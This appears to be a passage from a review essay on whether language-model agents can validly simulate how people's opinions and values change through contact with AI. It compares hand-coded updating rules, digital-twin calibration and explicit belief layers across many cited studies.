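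$$V(p)=(1-p)\,V_h+p\,V_a+p(1-p)\,D^2$$

If all players give their partner's wording the same fixed weight, every round shrinks this variance by the same factor on average, whatever the share of agents. The curve of variance against the share of agents therefore keeps its shape, with at most one hump. This can explain the trouble at a third and the recovery at 75%, since two camps divide a group most when both are sizeable. But such a curve cannot dip before it rises, so the rule cannot also produce the extra agreement at 12.5%. For that, people and agents must give their partners' wording different weights, or the weights must change with the share of agents. Chen and colleagues found signs of both. People adapted more than agents in the early rounds, and they were less reluctant to adopt wording they took for AI-written when agents were in the majority.

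Replacing the 24 people with language models would probably remove the puzzle. Before the first round, the agents' descriptions resembled one another far more than the people's did. Simulated people would presumably start close to the agents too, so there would be no distance $D$ between the two groups and nothing for an intermediate share of agents to disrupt.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each share of agents was tested in only one group and luck partly determines which description wins in such a game. The significance tests compare players within those single groups, so they cannot rule out that one group agreed poorly by chance. Two more groups in which a third of the players were agents also agreed poorly, which is some evidence that the dip is real. The researchers had told the agents in these groups to be more accommodating or more stubborn. With a smaller Qwen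 model, however, similarity at a third was 0.725 and there was no dip. Players were also paid to agree on wording that didn't matter to them, which is very different from giving up a value.

Other work supports the general point about thresholds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) examined how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. In human groups the threshold is 21% to 25%. The researchers could estimate a threshold for seven of twelve language models, and none fell within that range. The only result on opinions, as opposed to conventions, is preliminary. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found that networks of people and agents ended less polarized than networks of people alone.

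### AI influence with simulated people

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, asked a similar question about contested opinions, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. They simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played the people. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale over several rounds, with a memory of the last four replies from peers or from an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it the person's profile, the person's last answer or no information about the person. They measured influence as the absolute difference between the average final ratings with and without the adviser.

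In socially mixed groups, a neutral adviser without personal information changed the average by 0.07 points, and a disagreeing one changed it by 0.12. A disagreeing adviser that knew the person's profile changed it by 0.21. In groups of similar people, the neutral adviser changed the average by 0.12. Grisold and Schneider conclude that personalisation strengthens an AI that takes sides, that disagreement moves people more than agreement, and that a neutral AI can weaken echo chambers. They present these conclusions as hypotheses and say the results are not direct evidence about human groups.

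All the sizes depend on the substitution of language models for people, since they measure how easily three models change their ratings. The personalisation finding has a further problem, because the adviser receives the same profile that tells the simulated person whom to be, so its arguments can repeat the wording of that person's own prompt. Simulated users in PRISM-X repeated their profiles far more than people did. Real participants there chose the model with a description of them in its prompt less often than the ordinary one, but mostly because its answers were shorter, and their preference doesn't show which model would persuade them more. Moore and colleagues cite research in which personalised models did persuade people more, so the hypothesis may well be right, but the simulation adds little evidence for it.

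Grisold and Schneider point out that disagreement has a greater effect partly because someone who already strongly agrees has no room to move further. This would also be true of real users. The rest of the effect depends on how users react to being contradicted, and Huang found that simulators differ from people and from one another in this reaction.

The claim about echo chambers is the weakest. It depends on simulated groups of similar people becoming more extreme on their own, as real ones can, but the like-minded partisans simulated by Taubenfeld and colleagues became more moderate. The measure also ignores direction, so a larger score does not show that anyone moved toward the middle. Chance alone produces a positive score, because two runs without any adviser would rarely end at exactly the same average, and these differences may be larger when similar people shift their views together.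 A second set of discussions without the adviser would show how much of the 0.12 is noise. Grisold and Schneider still suggest that regulators might require AI companies to instruct their models to be neutral, but this simulation cannot predict how that policy would affect real groups.

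## Whether replacing the rule makes predictions more valid

A regulator deciding whether to require neutral AI advisers needs to predict what would happen to people's opinions if companies complied. Few researchers test their simulations on predictions about changes that nobody has made yet.

### Four kinds of validity

A simulation of opinion change can be valid in four senses. It is plausible if its conversations and overall curve look right to a reader. It matches outcomes if its agents end up with opinions like those of comparable people, for example with the same average spread. It matches the process if its agents change their minds when people do and for the same reasons. It predicts the effect of an intervention if altering something, such as the AI's instructions, shifts the simulated people's opinions as much as it would shift real people's.

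Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, judge models by operational validity, which is whether a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. In work on human–AI value change, that purpose is usually to predict the effect of a change. Matching the process matters mainly because a model with the right mechanism should stay accurate when circumstances change. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticises researchers who show that their agents are believable and then use them to explore unknown scenarios, which requires a plausible mechanism.

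*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that reproduces an outcome but misdescribes the process behind it. In 2,560 simulations, 48 language-model agents judged statements about which illnesses certain drugs treat, saw a summary of their network neighbours' judgements, and judged again, for ten rounds. The researchers fitted simple rules to the results. A rule that used an agent's current belief and the distribution of beliefs in the whole population closely reproduced the level of consensus in every scenario, even though the agents had seen only their neighbours' beliefs. This rule implies that rewiring the network would change nothing, but its close fit to the level of consensus is not evidence that rewiring would have no effect.

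### The argument for replacing the rule

The argument for language-model agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Predictions about value change depend on the rule for how people change their minds.
2. Hand-coded rules are largely arbitrary.
3. Language models have learned from human writing how people respond to arguments and to each other.
4. Therefore, simulations that use language models in place of hand-coded rules predict value change better.

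The simulation's predictions depend on the rule by which the simulated people update their beliefs. With the same AI and the same four people, different rules can lead to consensus, lasting disagreement or no change. If a language model replaces the hand-coded rule, the predictions depend equally on whatever rule the model follows.

The criticism that hand-coded rules are arbitrary is mostly fair. Larooij and Törnberg write that modellers often assumed whatever rule made sense to them, with no clear link to data or theory. Attempts to replicate the models almost always failed, and some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. But an arbitrary rule isn't always wrong, and the experiments by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache give some support to averaging as a model of single steps. An arbitrary choice also does less harm when it is easy to vary. If thresholds of 0.2 and 0.45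 lead to the same conclusion about an AI, it hardly matters which is right.

In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) grant that the text language models are trained on carries traces of how people "reason, argue, empathize, hesitate, and make decisions", but they doubt that this amounts to a model of people. GPT-4 did about as well as a six- or seven-year-old on tests of recognising that someone else holds a false belief. In a later study, language models did much worse when the stories were less typical, and they answered more accurately when the question used a verb like "think" rather than one like "look". Those models are old now, but the concern about wording remains. Most writing also presumably states an opinion without recording how the writer arrived at it, which is what an updating rule has to supply.

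### Five challenges that Anthis and colleagues call tractable

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the fullest case that researchers can overcome such problems. They begin with three results:

- Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the effects found in 70 US survey experiments. After an adjustment for measurement error, the correlation with the real effects was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the studies for which they had made forecasts.
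- Binz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama on data from 160 experiments, and the resulting model, Centaur, outperformed existing cognitive models.
- A 2024 study led by Park, who also led the work on the virtual town, gave a language model interview transcripts from 1,052 Americans. It predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

Anthis and colleagues then name five remaining challenges and suggest ways to address each.

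| Challenge | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: answers vary too little | Asked to pick a number from 11 to 20 in a strategic game, models nearly always choose 19 or 20, while the human median is 17 | Put long interviews in the prompt; add variation inside the model |
| Bias: the model misrepresents some groups | A model trained to avoid stereotypes may make half of all simulated chief executives women, although about 90% at the largest US companies are men | Convey demographics indirectly; correct only the biases that reduce accuracy |
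| Sycophancy: answers are too eager to please | GPT-4 is more trusting than people in trust games | Reverse some of the training as an assistant; ask for an expert's prediction instead of role-play |
| Alienness: human-looking answers come from a non-human mechanism | Simulated personality traits correlate with each other much more strongly than real ones | Simulate underlying traits; reassess as research on models' inner workings advances |
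| Generalization: accuracy drops in unfamiliar conditions | Predictions for subgroups are worse than those for whole populations | Test on data newer than the model; reassess as models improve |

The first three challenges do look tractable. In the DEBATE discussions, for instance, fine-tuning on human messages removed most of the excess agreement. Alienness and generalization look less tractable. Anthis and colleagues call these two more fundamental, and much of their advice is to keep testing as the technology improves. They have some grounds for optimism. Human minds and AI systems both have to model the same world efficiently, so their methods may converge, and Centaur's internal states predict human brain scans more consistently than the original Llama's do. But predictions about future AI systems require a human-like mechanism that works in unfamiliar conditions, and these two challenges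 put that in doubt.

The result from Hewitt and colleagues also supports using language models as outside experts who forecast people's responses, which differs from the use at issue here. They prompted GPT-4 to predict how people respond to messages, not to play a participant who talks with others for many rounds and reacts to its own earlier answers. A modeller could use such forecasts to set the coefficients of an ordinary equation.

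A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that language models overestimated effects on average in the two largest comparisons, one of them by Hewitt and colleagues. Size can determine the outcome of value change. In the lock-in equations of Qiu and colleagues, a population of 100 converges on the truth when trust is 0.08 but locks in when it is 0.12.

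Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations now for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. They list complete studies of things no experiment with people could cover, such as a large-scale policy change, among the most difficult uses, and they don't claim that simulations are ready for them. Most simulations of human–AI value change are studies of this kind.

### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

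*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulated people who answer realistically also react realistically when something changes. It uses data from an experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries received either one of 11 psychological interventions about climate change or none. Three language models simulated every participant. Li and Ji measured how far each simulated answer was from the real person's, and how far each intervention's simulated effect was from its real effect.

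On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, and those of two ordinary regressions by 23 to 24, so the methods were about equally realistic by that measure. But the language models' predictions of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, and the regressions' by only 4.3 to 4.4. This shows that realism is a poor guide to accuracy about effects, and across countries the correlation between the two errors was only 0.10. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human answers, so the comparison doesn't show that a guessed equation would also predict effects better than a language model.

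Choosing a prompt for its realism made the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the prompt that best matched people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before any real effect is known. The prompt they selected, which showed the model examples of similar respondents, increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

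Another prompt had the models reason from a psychological theory about values, beliefs and norms. It cut the error in the effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, the best overall result for every model. But it made GPT-4o mini's simulation less accurate about how people's beliefs relate to their behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in the simulation with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory.

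The three models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are small and dated. Stronger models may do better, but the comparison across 15 experiments that included GPT-6 Sol gives little reason to expect it. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares models' estimated effects with human findings on 30 tasks. It also reports that models can fail to reproduce the effects even when their knowledge agrees with people's.

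Simulated people also react to things that don't affect real people. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. So if an AI adviser significantly changes opinions in a simulation, that is weak evidence that it would change real people's opinions.

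### Assumptions in weights and prompts

The main argument against replacing the rule with language-model agents is that the agents still rely on an arbitrary assumption about how beliefs change. That assumption is now contained in billions of weights and a few paragraphs of prompt, where it is hard to inspect and vary.

Researchers could make up for this with careful validation, but in the early literature they rarely did. Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 simulations with language-model agents, found through a search in March 2025. Subjective validation was the main kind in 22 of them and the only kind in 15. It includes having people rate the agents' believability and pointing out a resemblance to a well-known social pattern. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the simulation, which is circular. Resemblance to a known pattern is also weak evidence, because the model may have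 been trained on studies that describe it. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, although language models behave differently from one run to the next.

About half of the reviewed studies did include some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models. Their review predates most of the experiments with matched human groups, and one person classified the studies.

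Cost is one reason for the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a simulation of 100 agents, each with ten interactions in each of 100 steps, cost about $5 with GPT-4.1 Nano at mid-2025 prices. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, the same test would cost $100,000. (They give $500,000, which doesn't match their own price of $100 per run.) An ordinary computer could run the same test on the DeGroot model at practically no cost.

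Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that the difficulty would remain even if language models had no technical flaws. In a thought experiment, they rebuild the Bass model, a classic equation for how a new product spreads:

$$f(t)=\big[p+q\,F(t)\big]\,\big[1-F(t)\big]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of people who have adopted the product so far and $f(t)$ the share who adopt it now. The number $p$ stands for the influence of advertising and $q$ for the influence of other people. Zeng and colleagues replace the equation with 100 language-model consumers, among them Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. They run into five dilemmas:

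- One step of the model stands for a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. A single chat between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of changing thoughts, and nobody has an established way to check whether it does.
- Realistic acquaintances talk about the weather. If the modeller tells them to discuss the product and decide within ten turns, the modeller is staging a decision that the simulation was supposed to produce.
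- A rule such as "adopt after six advertisements" would be simpler, but it would make the conversations pointless.
- Stony's persona must be firm enough to survive one enthusiastic anecdote from Novy and flexible enough to change over decades.
- At the end there is a curve and a mass of transcripts, but no $p$ or $q$ to adjust in order to find out why the curve looks as it does.

The fourth dilemma is especially serious for value change. A persona usually states a person's politics and initial opinion, so it holds fixed the views that the simulation is supposed to let change. Zeng and colleagues consider language-model agents best suited to situations where conversations unfold in natural time and a stable identity matters more than long-term change. In a simulation of how people's values evolve with AI, time is compressed and long-term change matters more than a stable identity.

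They overstate the lack of controls, though. In the first experiment by Chuang and colleagues, adding a sentence about confirmation bias to the prompt reliably widened the final spread of opinions, so prompts can serve as controls. But the same sentence had a different effect in each model.

Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, take the language model out of the simulation. A researcher describes a problem, the model proposes explicit rules, and the researcher edits them before any agent follows them. They tried this on Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few neighbours are like them. The language model proposed that a person moves when

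$$\alpha\cdot\text{similar neighbours}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{empty sites nearby}<\text{preference for similar neighbours}$$

where the first two quantities are shares and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Schelling's own rule has no term for empty sites. Tang and Törnberg see the addition as a hidden assumption made visible, but it could also be a mistake, since it makes people more content the more empty sites surround them. Either way, anyone can see the term and delete it.

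The rule produced segregated clusters, as expected. The language model's training data probably covered Schelling's work, so Tang and Törnberg added a less standard case, in which people who feel outnumbered stop voicing their opinions. A fifth of the population were AI agents that always spoke. About 80% of the people in the minority fell silent. Strongly amplifying minority posts removed the difference between the two camps, partly by making the majority quieter. The researchers used no human data in either case. Their rules are easier to criticise than a language model's weights, but nobody has shown that people follow those rules.

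### Testing an opaque agent

Psychologists learn about people, who are also opaque, by changing one thing at a time and observing what happens. Researchers can study a simulated group in the same way, so opacity alone is not a decisive objection to language-model agents. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes adding a possible mechanism to a simulation as a plain-language rule and measuring how the group's behaviour changes. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports running classic models, including Schelling's, once with the original rule and once with a language model. The agents had the same information and possible actions in both versions, so a consistent difference in the results would have to come from how they decide.

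*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends systematically checking whether a result depends on arbitrary choices about the model, prompt, persona or how agents interact. These checks can catch results that are probably not about people, such as one that disappears when the prompt is reworded, but they can miss faults that different models share. For example, all three untuned models in the DEBATE study over-converged in private ratings, so a check across those models would have missed the error. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* itself warns against treating simulation results as direct evidence about the people represented.

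Some researchers limit their claims instead. In the simulation behind *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models make only strategic decisions, such as how to divide investments, and explicit rules handle the rest. The conclusions concern patterns rather than exact figures. This restraint is sensible, but simulated patterns can also be wrong. When GPT-4o played the users in PRISM-X, a weak spiral of mutual flattery became a self-correcting loop. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that simulated people vary too little, so a simulation may miss cases in which a few extreme individuals reverse the usual outcome. Hullman and colleagues caution that even ranking interventions by simulated effect is less precise than it looks.

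### Whether biases cancel in a comparison

A biased simulation could still predict the effect of a change if the bias were the same with and without the change. In the DEBATE study, the spread of private opinions changed by −0.10 among people and by −0.34 among untuned Llama agents. Suppose a researcher added an AI adviser to the simulated groups and the spread then changed by −0.40. The right comparison is with the simulated groups that had no adviser, which gives an effect of −0.06. Comparing with the real groups would give −0.30, but most of that is the agents' usual over-convergence, which would have occurred without the adviser.

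That figure applies to people only if the language model's error simply adds to the real change and is equally large in both conditions. Hullman and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by Perkowski that states the requirement exactly. Let $Y_i(1)$ be person $i$'s real response with the adviser and $Y_i(0)$ the response without it. The simulated response is

$$\hat Y_i(Z)=Y_i(Z)+\eta_i+\beta_Z+\text{noise}$$

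where $Z$ is 1 or 0, $\eta_i$ is an error specific to the person, and $\beta_Z$ is an error specific to the condition. If the real effect is $\tau$, the average difference between the two simulated conditions is

$$\tau+\beta_1-\beta_0$$

Personal errors cancel however large they are, but condition-specific errors cancel only if they are equal. In a second version of the analysis, the two kinds of error multiply, giving $\eta_i\beta_Z$, so the personal errors no longer cancel automatically. The comparison then works only if $\eta_i(\beta_1-\beta_0)$ averages zero across people. The adviser may therefore change the error for individual twins, provided these changes cancel out across the group.

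The table shows how much the −0.06 depends on this assumption. It takes an initial spread of 1 for simplicity.

| Assumption about the language model's error | Adviser's effect on real people |
|---|---|
| It adds −0.24 with or without the adviser | −0.06 |
| It adds −0.24 without the adviser and −0.30 with it | 0 |
| Agents exaggerate every change by the same factor, 3.4 | −0.02 |
| Agents over-converge, but the adviser removes the same share of the remaining spread as among people | −0.08 |

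There is good reason to expect the error to change when an assistant joins the group, because an assistant can introduce errors that cannot occur without one. Huang found that GPT-6 Luna, playing a user, disputed an assistant's claims mainly when they were wrong, whereas real users disputed them mainly when the assistant challenged their beliefs.

Long simulations can also hide an adviser's effect, because agents that converge on their own leave little spread for the adviser to reduce. Suppose people's spread would stay at 1 without an adviser and fall to 0.5 with one. If simulated agents lose 5% of their spread each round even without an adviser, they have about 0.08 left after 50 rounds. An adviser that halves this appears to reduce spread by only 0.04, less than a tenth of the real 0.5, so a researcher would conclude that the adviser is nearly harmless.

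Li and Ji's simulated effects were differences between two simulated conditions, so their results show that the errors in the two conditions often don't cancel in practice. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) therefore requires researchers who claim a difference to calibrate both conditions against human data and to test separately whether the simulated effect is close enough to the human one. To make such a claim about the adviser, they would have to run at least some human groups with it and some without it.

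### One model on both sides

The same language model can play both the people and the AI in a simulation of human–AI value change, as GPT-4.1 Nano did in the lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues.

Suppose an AI keeps arguing for a position of 0.8 to people whose average opinion is 0.5 and would otherwise stay there. If they move a tenth of the way toward 0.8 each round, they end at 0.8, so the AI's effect is +0.3. Now suppose the AI's own model plays the people and also pulls them a tenth of the way toward its own position, 0.8, each round. They end at 0.8 with or without the AI, so its long-run effect appears to be zero. If a different model plays the people and pulls them equally strongly toward 0.4, they end at 0.6 with the AI and 0.4 without it, an effect of +0.2. Comparing simulated groups with and without the AI removes some other biases, but it hides the AI's effect when the same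 model plays both the AI and the people.

Using the same model for the people and the AI also undermines the simulation of the feedback loop between them. Real people bring experiences and values that the AI did not supply, and the AI learns from them. In the simulation, the AI learns from text that its own model generated.

Giving each simulated person a different persona may not help much. In simulations by Savcisens and colleagues, assigning agents different social roles, such as physician or mathematician, hardly affected the group's consensus, while mixing in models fine-tuned for different fields changed it a lot. Job titles are much less detailed than full personas, and the topics were medical facts, so the result may not carry over to values. Still, it suggests that 100 personas on one model would vary less than their descriptions suggest.

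Using different models for the people and the AI is an easy precaution, and repeating the simulation with the models swapped would show how much the choice matters. The two sides still wouldn't be fully independent, because developers train their models on overlapping text, some of which now comes from other models. Savcisens and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI-generated share of posts on the question-and-answer site Quora rose from 2% in 2022 to 39% by late 2024. A model trained on recent text therefore learns to imitate people partly from text written by AI.

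### Decades that nobody has observed

Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, so no data exist on how values change over decades of contact with them. The experiments on moral persuasion by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues followed people for two weeks.

Results from a short follow-up can be consistent with very different long-term outcomes. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the difference in rule-based judgement between the two groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations in two weeks. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will practically disappear within a year, but if it levels off at 0.5, more than half of the original difference will be permanent. Equations can't show which is right, but a modeller who uses them has to choose a rate of decay, and others can try a different one. In a simulation with language-model agents, the rate depends on the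 memory, the prompt and how much time each conversation represents, and the researcher may never have chosen it deliberately.

Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data, which makes scenarios without historical precedent especially risky to simulate. No training text describes people who have consulted an AI about moral questions since childhood. Such people may update their beliefs differently from people today, for instance by trusting AI more or by learning to discount it. A hand-coded equation also misses this difference unless the modeller lets its coefficients change.

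Anthis and colleagues suggest testing parts of a large simulation on people when the whole can't be tested. For value change, the parts could include a single conversation, the persistence of its effect over several months, and the influence of one user on another. Good results on each would make a long simulation more credible, although small errors in the parts could still accumulate.

They also recommend publishing a simulation's predictions before anyone collects the human data, preferably alongside forecasts by human experts. Researchers could do this for a panel of chatbot users over the next year, with one set of predictions from a fitted equation and another from language-model agents. Neither method could then benefit from hindsight, and researchers could compare both sets of predictions with the panel data to see which came closer. When Anthis and colleagues reviewed the field in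 2025, they had not seen anyone preregister a simulation's predictions.

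## Adding explicit rules and human data to language-model agents

Publishing a forecast in advance can reveal that a simulation is wrong, but it doesn't produce a better one. Fine-tuning the language model on human discussions and starting the agents with people's real opinions both help, but the language model still determines how opinions change. Some researchers have therefore returned to an explicit rule for changing opinions and use the language model only to write and read messages.

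### A belief stored outside the language model

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, released in September 2026, each agent's opinion is a probability $b$ that the first of two opposing statements is right. When an agent speaks, four things happen:

1. The program turns the speaker's probability into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced".
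2. A language model receives the phrase and writes a comment of one or two sentences, without numbers.
3. The same model, now prompted as an impartial appraiser, reads the comment and returns a number $e$ from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports the first statement.
4. An equation combines $e$ with each listener's belief.

The equation keeps two running tallies, $\alpha$ for the first statement and $\beta$ for the second, and the belief is $b=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each comment they become

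$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha_0+\gamma(\alpha-\alpha_0)+e,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta_0+\gamma(\beta-\beta_0)+(1-e)$$

The starting tallies $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent an agent's initial opinion, and their sum, $\kappa$, is its stubbornness. The researchers set only the initial opinion and $\kappa$ separately for each agent. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ is 0.7 for every agent, so earlier comments lose 30% of their weight with each new comment, while the starting tallies keep their full weight.

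An agent with an initial belief of 0.25 and a stubbornness of 4 starts with tallies of 1 and 3. A comment appraised at 0.8 changes them to 1.8 and 3.2, and the belief rises to 0.36. If all later comments also score 0.8, the belief levels off at 0.50. With a stubbornness of 32, the belief would rise to 0.27 after the first comment and level off at 0.30. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives the same end points for susceptibilities of 0.45 and 0.09.

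Forgetting makes lasting disagreement possible here. At $\gamma=1$, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the evidence eventually outweighs any starting tally, so even the most stubborn agent would end at 0.8. The researchers chose $\gamma=0.7$ from trial runs of the equation, not from data on how people forget.

They also tested whether an agent's stubbornness, $\kappa$, is preserved when beliefs are put into words and converted back. Twenty agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads, with $\kappa$ set from 0.5 to 32. The researchers then estimated $\kappa$ from how far each listener had moved relative to the speaker's actual belief. In all four language models, the estimates were in the right order but too low. They were 25 to 30 for a true value of 32, and 2.5 to 3.8 for a true value of 4. The estimates for 0.5 ranged from −0.1 to 0.3, too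 inaccurate to be useful. The calculation also uses the beliefs recorded by the program, so a reader with only the transcripts couldn't repeat it.

The belief layer deals with hidden assumptions fairly well, since anyone can read and change its rule. It also lets researchers adjust conformity. When some agents were stubborn, disagreement lasted at about the level the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. But researchers still have to supply realistic starting opinions and a realistic $\kappa$, and the study used no human data for either. The rule also has the limits of averaging. As a committed minority grew from 5% to 40% of the group, the majority moved toward it smoothly, without the tipping point that experimenters have found when human groups change a convention.

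### An explicit rule tested on people

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, compared a related rule with human data. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, and a program trained on people's ratings scores their strength. The opinion $S$, from −1 to 1, is then

$$S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1,\qquad L=\sum_i p_i\,\ln(1+s_i\,g_i)$$

where $p_i$ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and $s_i$ is its strength. The weight $g_i$ equals one setting, anchoring, for arguments the agent started with, and another, uptake, for arguments it heard later. Near-duplicates on the same side count once. That might limit the double counting behind lock-in in the equations of Qiu and colleagues, provided the program recognises an argument when an AI repeats it in new words.

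The researchers gave the rule the arguments that 2,495 participants in the DEBATE discussions had received and used it to predict their final private ratings. The typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changes. Even this 5% reduction in error may not come entirely from the arguments, because an anchoring value below 1 moves every initial opinion toward neutral before the person has heard anything.

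A single setting for everyone fits badly because people responded so differently. More than half didn't change their rating at all, 542 moved in the direction of the arguments, and 400 moved against them. Fitting the settings only to those who moved with the arguments reduced the error for that group from 0.718 to 0.395. But the researchers sorted people into these groups using their final ratings, which a forecaster would not have.

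An explicit rule doesn't automatically reduce conformity. In debates between two agents whose opinions started 1.5 apart, the final gap was 0.53 with the rule and 1.12 when a prompt told the language model to reconsider its own stance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the opinion changes largely reflect the rule the researcher chose. Their design has an advantage over a transcript alone because others can trace a change to particular arguments, but researchers still have to find the right settings.

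### Attitudes after a march in Dublin

Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, describes a framework from April 2026 that puts more psychology into the equation. It simulates 100 social media users during the 15 days from an anti-immigration march in Dublin. Each day, a small Mistral model reads news, the agent's profile and its recent posts, and writes a new post. A second call to the model scores the post from −1 (strongly pro-immigration) to +1 (strongly anti-immigration). The agent's attitude $x$ then follows

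$$x(t)=I\,x(t-1)+(1-I)\big[0.4\,y(t)+0.3\,c\,(\bar y(t)-x(t-1))+0.3\,B(t)\big]$$

where $y$ is the score of the agent's own post and $\bar y$ the average score of its neighbours' posts. Inertia $I$ is higher for less open agents, and $c$ combines conformity with trust in peers. The composite belief $B$ adds up perceived economic, cultural and security threats and subtracts humanitarian concern.

In the belief layer, the language model's wording affects only the listeners. Here, an agent's own post has the largest weight inside the brackets, so any slant in the model's writing feeds back into the agent that wrote it. Agents don't read their neighbours' posts, and social influence reaches them only as an average score, which removes much of the reason for using a language model.

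Reji based the mix of agents on surveys and election research, with 45% centrists, 25% pro-immigration, 20% far right and 10% media. This makes the starting opinions more realistic for the population, though the range within each group is still a guess. Conformity is weak by design, because neighbours can close at most about 11% of the gap in a day.

The equation nevertheless pulls agents toward the middle. Suppose everyone has an attitude of 0.8, posts exactly that, and has an inertia of 0.75 and a composite belief of 0.5. Although everyone agrees, the attitude falls to 0.72 the next day and to about 0.30 after 15 days. This happens because the peer term is a difference, which is zero when everyone agrees, while the other terms are levels, so the bracketed expression is too small. Even with the highest possible composite belief, such a group would settle at 0.5. A language model can moderate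 its agents just as much, but here a reader can work out the cause by hand. Reji presents the framework as a tool for testing theories and reports no comparison with later polls.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Statistical calibration leaves the agents as they are and corrects the final estimate. The researcher asks the same questions of a small human sample and of their digital twins, measures how far the twins are off, and adjusts the result from a much larger simulated sample. Hullman and colleagues describe several versions. For an average, one of them is

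$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{twins}}-\bar f_{\text{all}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average among the real people, $\bar f_{\text{twins}}$ the average among their twins, and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ the average in the large simulated sample. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the simulation counts.

In an invented example, 200 people talk with an AI adviser for a month, and their opinions shift by 4 points on average. Their simulated twins shift by 9 points, and 10,000 other simulated people shift by 10. The simulation alone would give an estimate of 10. With $\lambda=1$, the corrected estimate is $4-(9-10)=5$, which is the same as subtracting from 10 the 5 points by which the twins' shift exceeded the real people's. The gap between the two simulated groups suggests that the 200 people were slightly harder to move than the wider population, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate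 adjusts for this. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate is the human average of 4.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how well the twins predict individuals. The highest correlation that Proma and colleagues found for first ratings was 0.31. If the twins' shifts had that correlation with people's and varied as much, the best $\lambda$ would be about 0.3 and the estimate would be 4.3, about as precise as one from 221 people instead of 200. Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.7. Real gains have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and colleagues in which 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of a human sample from 10,000 to at most 11,275.

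The method can use an inaccurate language model, because a poor one gets a small $\lambda$. The real and simulated people must come from the same population, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to match. The developer must not have trained the model on the sample's answers, and the sample must be large enough to measure the error reliably.

These conditions matter most in confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance and reports how uncertain the answer is. Without a correction, even accurate predictions can mislead if their errors are related to what is being studied. In a test by Egami and colleagues, 90% of predicted labels were correct, but estimates based on them were off by about 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

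Exploratory research can tolerate more error. A company could simulate 50 versions of an adviser without correction and test the most promising few on people, so a false lead would mean one failed pilot. Even then, relying on simulations for small effects is risky. In simulations by Manning and colleagues, the direction was right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two errors were among the smaller effects.

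Calibration can correct a reported average for the combined effect of wrong starting opinions and excess conformity, even if the researcher doesn't know how much each contributed. It doesn't reveal the agents' hidden assumptions or change their behaviour, so if the simulation continues, the agents start the next round with their uncorrected opinions.

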